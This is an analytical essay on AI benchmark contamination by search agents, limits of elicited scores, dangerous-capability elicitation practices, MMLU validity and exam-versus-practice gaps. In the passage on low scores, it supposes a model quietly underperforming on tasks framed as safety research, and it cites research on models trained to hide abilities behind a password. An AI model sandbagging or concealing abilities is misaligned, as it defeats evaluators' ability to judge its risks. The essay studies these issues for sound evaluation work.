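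The main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, a downloadable agent whose searches and page visits are all visible. The team tested it on six sets of medical or biological questions, keeping only the longer half of the questions from MedMCQA and from the medical subjects of MMLU. Medbullets contains practice questions for the American licensing exam, and HLE-149 contains 149 checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The last column below excludes questions with an explicit answer leak and is calculated from the study's scores for each group of questions.

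| Exam | Questions with a leaked answer | Score without search | Score with search | With search, leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MMLU, medical | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| HLE-149 | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
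| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

On MedMCQA, the agent found published answers to almost a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those questions right. Leaving them out lowers the score by about 2.5 points, far less than the 15 points that search added. This drop is a fair estimate of how much the leaked answers raised the score only if those questions were about as hard as the others. If they were harder, or if the detector missed many leaks, the leaked answers raised the score by more.

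The study reports that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score on HLE-149 (24.8%) and its score on the questions without metadata leakage (20.8%). But only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so answer leaks can explain at most 2 points of the difference. The questions without metadata leakage may also have differed in difficulty from the rest.

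The lower levels of leakage did not reliably help. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with metadata leakage than on those without it. Leaking the explicit answer had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before such a leak and 90% of the time one turn later. The 8% figure is somewhat too low because the team counted turns with no provisional answer as wrong.

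Wang and colleagues also tested commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. For 60 of them, Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so even widespread leakage can add very little when a model already answers nearly every question correctly. Leaks could raise scores much more on MedXpertQA or HLE, where scores without search are lower.

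Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA. Its leakage rate on PubMedQA was 78% according to the study's main text and 65 out of 100 according to the appendix. Restricting an agent to reputable sources does not prevent leaks if the exam came from those sources.

### Agents that check what they already know

A search agent can also score well by recalling a likely answer from training and using the web just to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of short-answer questions meant to require long web searches.

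Without tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. In the next experiment, six models averaged 26.1% without tools. When they searched a fixed collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer, their average fell to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%.

The paper interprets this as a sign that agents mainly look for support for their own guesses and get lost when there is none. Misleading documents could also explain the drop, because the remaining collection included texts chosen to look relevant without containing the answer. In the search records, which are more direct evidence, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within three rounds less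 than a third of the time.

To make recall less useful, the team wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. The ranking of models also changed, so BrowseComp had partly measured knowledge from training.

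This kind of benchmark goes out of date as new models train on more recent text. *LiveBrowseComp* is also available on Hugging Face, where agents have found copies of other benchmarks.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest defence is to block known sources of leaked answers. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE with web search, it blocked Hugging Face, the exam's own site, several homework sites, and individual papers and posts that discuss the questions. Another Claude model then checked every transcript for signs of a leaked answer. Staff reviewed the cases it flagged and scored the answer as incorrect when they confirmed a leak.

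Even so, an improved check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A blocklist covers only sites someone has thought to include, and new copies keep appearing. Filtering by date also has gaps because some pages have missing or incorrect dates.

Marking every leaked answer wrong can lower a score too much. The improved check also found 11 leaks in a BrowseComp test that used several agents at once. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell by 0.24 points, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.87.

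Benchmark creators may also require users to register before downloading the questions, or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Both measures work only if everyone who shares the questions keeps them in place. Han and colleagues found openly accessible copies of HLE and GPQA, whose official versions require registration. Some uploaders had also removed the canary string.

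Logs of retrieved text let outsiders look for leaks that the evaluator missed. Many commercial agents provide only a summary and a list of URLs, and a page may have changed by the time anyone checks it. However, publishing full logs can cause new leaks, because the logs contain the test questions.

The pages in a fixed, published datastore don't change, and every model gets the same material. The datastore still needs to be filtered for test answers, and a score obtained with it is weaker evidence of how well an agent searches the real web.

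Keeping the questions private protects against all four routes, as long as the questions don't leak. But outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, and testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. A search agent may also send parts of them to a search engine.

A public alternative is to use an exam held after the model's training cutoff. Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview on one such exam, the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, and it scored 98.2%. The model could not have memorised that exam, although new exams may resemble old ones. The result makes it less likely that o1-preview's 96.0% on MedQA came mainly from memorised questions, but the two exams may differ in difficulty.

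This protection lasts only until the questions and answers are online. After that, a search agent can look them up, and later models may train on them.

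## What an elicited score is evidence of

Keeping leaked answers out of a test makes its score more trustworthy, but the score still describes only one model, one set of questions and one elicitation method. People usually want to conclude that the model can or cannot do something, that it is better than a rival, or that it will do well at work. Each of these broader conclusions needs extra premises.

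### From a low score to a missing ability

The conclusion that a model lacks an ability because it did badly on an exam needs three premises:

1. The model scored close to the guessing rate with this elicitation.
2. The prompt, token limit and scoring rule would have let a model with the ability score well.
3. The model used whatever ability it had.

A low exam score doesn't establish that a model lacks the ability being tested. Llama 2 70B scored 14 points higher on MedQA when the prompt included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning than it did with a direct prompt, so its direct-prompt score was well below what it could achieve. A bad scoring rule can also lower a score by marking correct answers wrong.

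Premise 3 can also fail. For example, a model might complete 15% of a set of coding tasks when the prompt presents them as work on a commercial product, but only 10% when they are presented as safety research, and not disclose that it is doing worse work. An evaluator who ran only the safety version would underestimate the model's coding ability by a third.

Even so, a low score is some evidence that the ability is missing. How strong it is depends on how often the procedure misses an ability that is there. If a model without the ability always scores low, then

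P(ability, given a low score) = π × m ÷ (π × m + 1 − π)

Here π is the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and m is the chance that the procedure misses it. If π is 50% and a crude procedure misses the ability 40% of the time, a low score still leaves a 29% chance that the model has it. With a thorough procedure that misses it 5% of the time, that chance falls to 5%.

The best defence of premise 2 is therefore to try several different procedures. If five procedures each missed the ability 40% of the time, and their failures were independent, all five would miss it only about 1% of the time. But failures are rarely independent, and five rewordings of a direct prompt will tend to fail together.

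### Why the best possible score needs limits

An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by looking for the model's best possible score, the highest accuracy it reaches with any elicitation:

best(M, B) = highest Acc(M, B, E) over every elicitation E

But a prompt that contains the answer key is also an elicitation, and with it any model that can copy a letter scores 100%, regardless of its medical knowledge. The *RAGSTRESS* experiment came close to this. Its undamaged documents stated the answers, and even the weakest model scored 98.6% with them.

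Even if the answer key is kept out of the prompt, an evaluator can raise a model's score by using the key to choose between prompts or attempts. Suppose a model guesses at random on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. If the evaluator tries 1,000 prompts and the scores vary independently, the best prompt will score about 35%. If the evaluator instead allows ten guesses per question and counts a question as solved when any guess is right, the model will score about 94%.

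A best score therefore means something only after the evaluator has fixed the allowed procedures, P, and a budget, c:

best(M, B, P, c) = highest Acc(M, B, E) over the procedures in P that cost at most c

Different limits lead to scores that measure different things.

| What the evaluator allows | What the best score measures |
|---|---|
| The question and an immediate answer | What the model can recall or work out almost at once |
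| Written reasoning, up to a token limit | What it can recall or work out with more computation |
| A fixed library without the test questions | What the model and the search can do together |
| The open web | The same, plus the use of anything published about the exam |
| The answer key | Copying |

Passages retrieved from CompactDS raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU-Pro score by 13 points. The score without retrieval is the better guide to what the model learned in training. The score with retrieval describes the combined system of model, library and search program, so it is more useful to a hospital that plans to install the whole system.

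Even a closed-book score depends on the prompt as well as on what the weights contain. Models can recall some facts only after writing about related ones, and adding passages from a model's own training text to the prompt can raise its score. A closed-book failure shows only that one prompt did not bring out the fact, and training may still have left some trace of it.

### How safety evaluators set the limits

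The gap between a model's score and what it could do matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers may use a low score on such a test to argue that a model is safe to release, but if the evaluator missed an ability, someone with a better prompt may find it later.

That gap can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training computation would have. Fang and colleagues' average figure for retrieval alone, 4.9, is just below this range. Researchers following the institute's protocol should choose a baseline, run a pilot study, avoid data leaks and share both positive and negative results. The paper also describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to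 transfer between models or tasks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers one way to choose the allowed procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the code's requirements alongside what developers report. Companies that sign the code must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the companies expect customers to use it. This requirement rules out giving the model the answer key, since someone attacking a computer network does not have one, but it allows tools, long reasoning and further training if a likely attacker could use them.

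The same standard helps decide when repeated attempts should count. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve 72% of such challenges. This scoring is a reasonable measure of danger, because a hacker can see which attempt got in. It would be less reasonable for medical diagnosis, because a patient given twelve different diagnoses usually cannot tell which one is right.

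In November 2025, the institute's comparison listed elicitation methods for three of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute found no mention of any methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Without knowing the methods, readers cannot judge how much weight to give a low score.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives guidelines for what to do after a model fails, and sorts failures into three kinds. It aims to estimate what someone could get from the model with a moderate amount of extra work. That work includes fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, whereas exam studies keep them fixed.

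| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off the task instructions | Fix the fault and rerun the task, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but let failures on the final test stand |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and let remaining failures stand |

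On a medical exam, a response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer letter could be a spurious failure or a trade-off. MedGemma's choice of a drug that would make a poisoned patient worse looks like a real failure.

These rules deliberately favour higher scores. METR tells evaluators to correct spurious failures and warns them not to use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total. That suits a test whose main purpose is to avoid underestimating danger. In a comparison between companies, the same rules would give an advantage to the company that spent the most time looking for reasons to discount its model's failures.

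METR also recommends that evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. If a capable second team fails, the low score is much better evidence. METR had not tested its method for sorting failures when it published the guidelines, and it describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

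Prompting does not always recover an ability that a model has been trained to hide. Researchers trained models to conceal abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting recovered those abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered them in the hardest programming test.

### From a high score to an ability

The conclusion that a model has an ability because it did well with a tuned procedure needs four premises:

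1. The model scored high with the procedure.
2. Neither the procedure nor the training data contained answers to the test questions.
3. The evaluator did not choose the procedure by its score on those questions.
4. A model without the ability could not have scored that high.

This argument is in one respect easier to defend than the argument from a low score, because one success with an allowed procedure shows that the model and the procedure can do the task together, while a failure always leaves other procedures untried. An evaluator can also support premise 3 by holding back questions until the prompt is final, as Nori and colleagues did with Medprompt, and can search for leaks that would undermine premise 2.

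Premise 4 is harder to support, because it depends on how people wrote the questions. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested it by giving 12 models the answer options without the questions, for 1,000 items each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, the school science exam. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where most items have four options.

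Some of this success came from flaws in the items. One item, shown without its question, had the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, on the grounds that it was the only object that did not belong in a kitchen. The missing question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

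But models also succeeded by using real knowledge. Balepur and colleagues read 180 chains of reasoning that three models wrote for ARC items without seeing the questions. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements and tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

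These reasoning chains are only partial evidence of how the models chose their answers. They passed three checks of whether the reasoning fitted the answers, but such checks cannot prove that the models chose for the reasons they wrote. Balepur and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some items in training, although none of the guesses repeated a question word for word.

The options-only score is still useful as a second baseline, like the 55.2% that always answering "yes" earns on PubMedQA. If F is a model's accuracy with the full item and O is its accuracy with the options alone, then

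share of items it got right only with the question ≥ F − O

A model that scores 90% with the questions and 55% with only the answer options needed the question for at least 35% of the items, and maybe for more, because some of its options-only answers were lucky guesses. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA without reasoning, their scores with and without the questions were close, so their scores with the questions are weak evidence of graduate-level knowledge. The gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first.

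The best defence of premise 4 is therefore to narrow the conclusion. A high score on new, well-written questions is hard to explain without some relevant ability, but the exam's title may not describe that ability well.

### What MMLU measures

MMLU's title promises a measure of language understanding, and many readers treat the overall score as a measure of general ability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined whether a single number can do that job. They used the results of 1,000 downloadable models on all 14,042 of the test questions they collected and estimated the difficulty of each question with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

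P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2.

This formula assumes that each model has one ability. Paquin and Jain compared it with a version that gives each model two abilities, one for STEM questions and one for all others. The two-ability version predicted withheld results better. But the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, so models that are good at one kind of question are nearly always good at the other.

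The paper goes further, concluding that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts at the expense of reasoning, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Some of it relies on treating STEM questions as tests of reasoning and all other questions as tests of recall, even though college biology counts as STEM and formal logic does not. The team also scored each question on nine features of its text, such as the number of reasoning operations and the share of names. Together, these features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. Under the strictest test, only the share of names clearly had a different effect in STEM than in other subjects.

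Paquin and Jain also measured what happens when someone uses the overall ranking to pick a model for scientific work. Of the top 50 models overall, 11 (22%) were not in the top 50 on STEM questions. Random groups of the same number of subjects displaced 22.4%. The STEM result is therefore weak evidence against using a single score, because any small selection of subjects would have changed the ranking about as much.

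The study therefore suggests that MMLU's overall score is a fair summary for most of these models, although it can mislead for a minority that are unusually strong in STEM, such as Qwen2 72B. About 78% of the questions are outside STEM, so that strength raises the overall score only a little. The results may not carry over to the leading commercial models, which the study did not include. Sorting questions by whether they need a calculation, as Sprague and colleagues did by checking for an equals sign, would more directly test recall against reasoning.

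### From two scores to a better model

The conclusion that one model is better than another because it scored higher needs these premises:

1. Both models answered the same questions.
2. The gap is too large to be chance.
3. The gap comes from the models and not from how well the procedure suited each of them.
4. The exam measures the ability that matters to the reader.

Premise 1 often fails. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in their 2025 model releases. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. GPQA Diamond was one of the few that many developers used. Companies also choose which results to highlight, so a model may have done badly on a benchmark that its announcement leaves out.

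When two models have taken the same exam, premise 3 becomes the main problem. An evaluator can give every model the same standard prompt or look for the procedure that works best for each model.

A standard prompt is cheap and easy to repeat, and it stops a company from gaining an advantage by spending more on prompts. However, the same prompt can still favor some models over others. In tests by Aali and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far below o3-mini on medical calculations with the standard prompt, but the gap disappeared when each model had its best prompt.

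Using the best procedure for each model is closer to what a skilled user would do. But it also makes scores easier to manipulate, because they depend on how hard somebody searched for a procedure, how much computation they used and whether they chose the procedure using the test questions. A developer usually knows its own model better than a rival's. In the 2023 comparison of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, which model scored higher depended on the procedure.

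ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how large the effect can be outside exams. (It is unrelated to the ARC science exam.) The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table gives the scores Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
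|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the standard setup and by 2.5 on the adapted one, where there was almost no room left to improve. Claude led on the standard setup, but its 81.2% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% because the two scores come from different procedures.

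OpenAI had argued for adapted setups in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says evaluators should use these settings because its products do. The company has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score for that earlier model of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, and the adapted run was also cheaper.

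ARC Prize now publishes both scores because it regards one as a measure of how models compare with the same minimal setup, and the other as a measure of how well each performs with the setup its developer built for it. Publishing both makes sense for exams too. A clinic that will paste questions into whichever model it buys should look at scores from a standard prompt. A company with engineers to tune the system should compare scores from the best procedure for each model, with the same budget and number of practice questions.

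If the same model scores higher under both procedures, by more than chance would explain, premise 3 is fairly safe to accept. If the order reverses, the evaluator can still say which model did better under each procedure, but has no good reason to call either better overall.

### From an exam to practice

The conclusion that a model will be competent in practice because it passed an exam needs the most support:

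1. The model scored high on the exam.
2. The exam covers the knowledge that the work requires.
3. The model can use that knowledge when nobody has selected the relevant facts or listed the options.
4. The people who use the model will give it the information it needs and act correctly on its answers.

Doctors complete supervised clinical training as well as a licensing exam, so the exam does not have to show on its own that they can practise medicine. Somebody who can recall the signs of a disease can usually also ask a patient about them, but a model may have one skill without the other. A model's results can vary even between the stages of a written case, as Chai and Zomorrodi found with 36 cases.

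Premise 4 is the weakest, and exams do not test it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested it directly in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or another source of their choice, such as a search engine.

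| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

In the study by Bean and colleagues, people who used a model did no better than those who used other sources. GPT-4o had scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt in tests by Nori and colleagues, so it did not lack medical knowledge. The problem arose in the conversation between the person and the model. Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures with real people.

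A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user gives the model enough information 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and the user accepts the right suggestion 60% of the time. These are invented figures, and the calculation treats any conversation that fails at one step as a failure overall:

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 34%

Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 100% would increase the result to only 36%, while raising the share of users who give enough information from 60% to 90% would increase it to 51%. On these figures, a model that asked better questions would help far more than one with a higher exam score.

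The study is a limited guide to practice. The participants were acting out written scenarios, and patients worried about a real illness might describe their symptoms more or less carefully. The three models are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The results are weak evidence about doctors, who know which findings to report and can recognise a bad suggestion.

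The best defense of exams is that knowledge still matters even when it is not enough. In the calculation above, a model that named the right condition only 30% of the time would lower the result to 11%. A low exam score from a trustworthy procedure is therefore a reason not to use a model for medical advice, while a high score is a reason to run the more expensive test, which compares people who do the task with the model to people who do it without.
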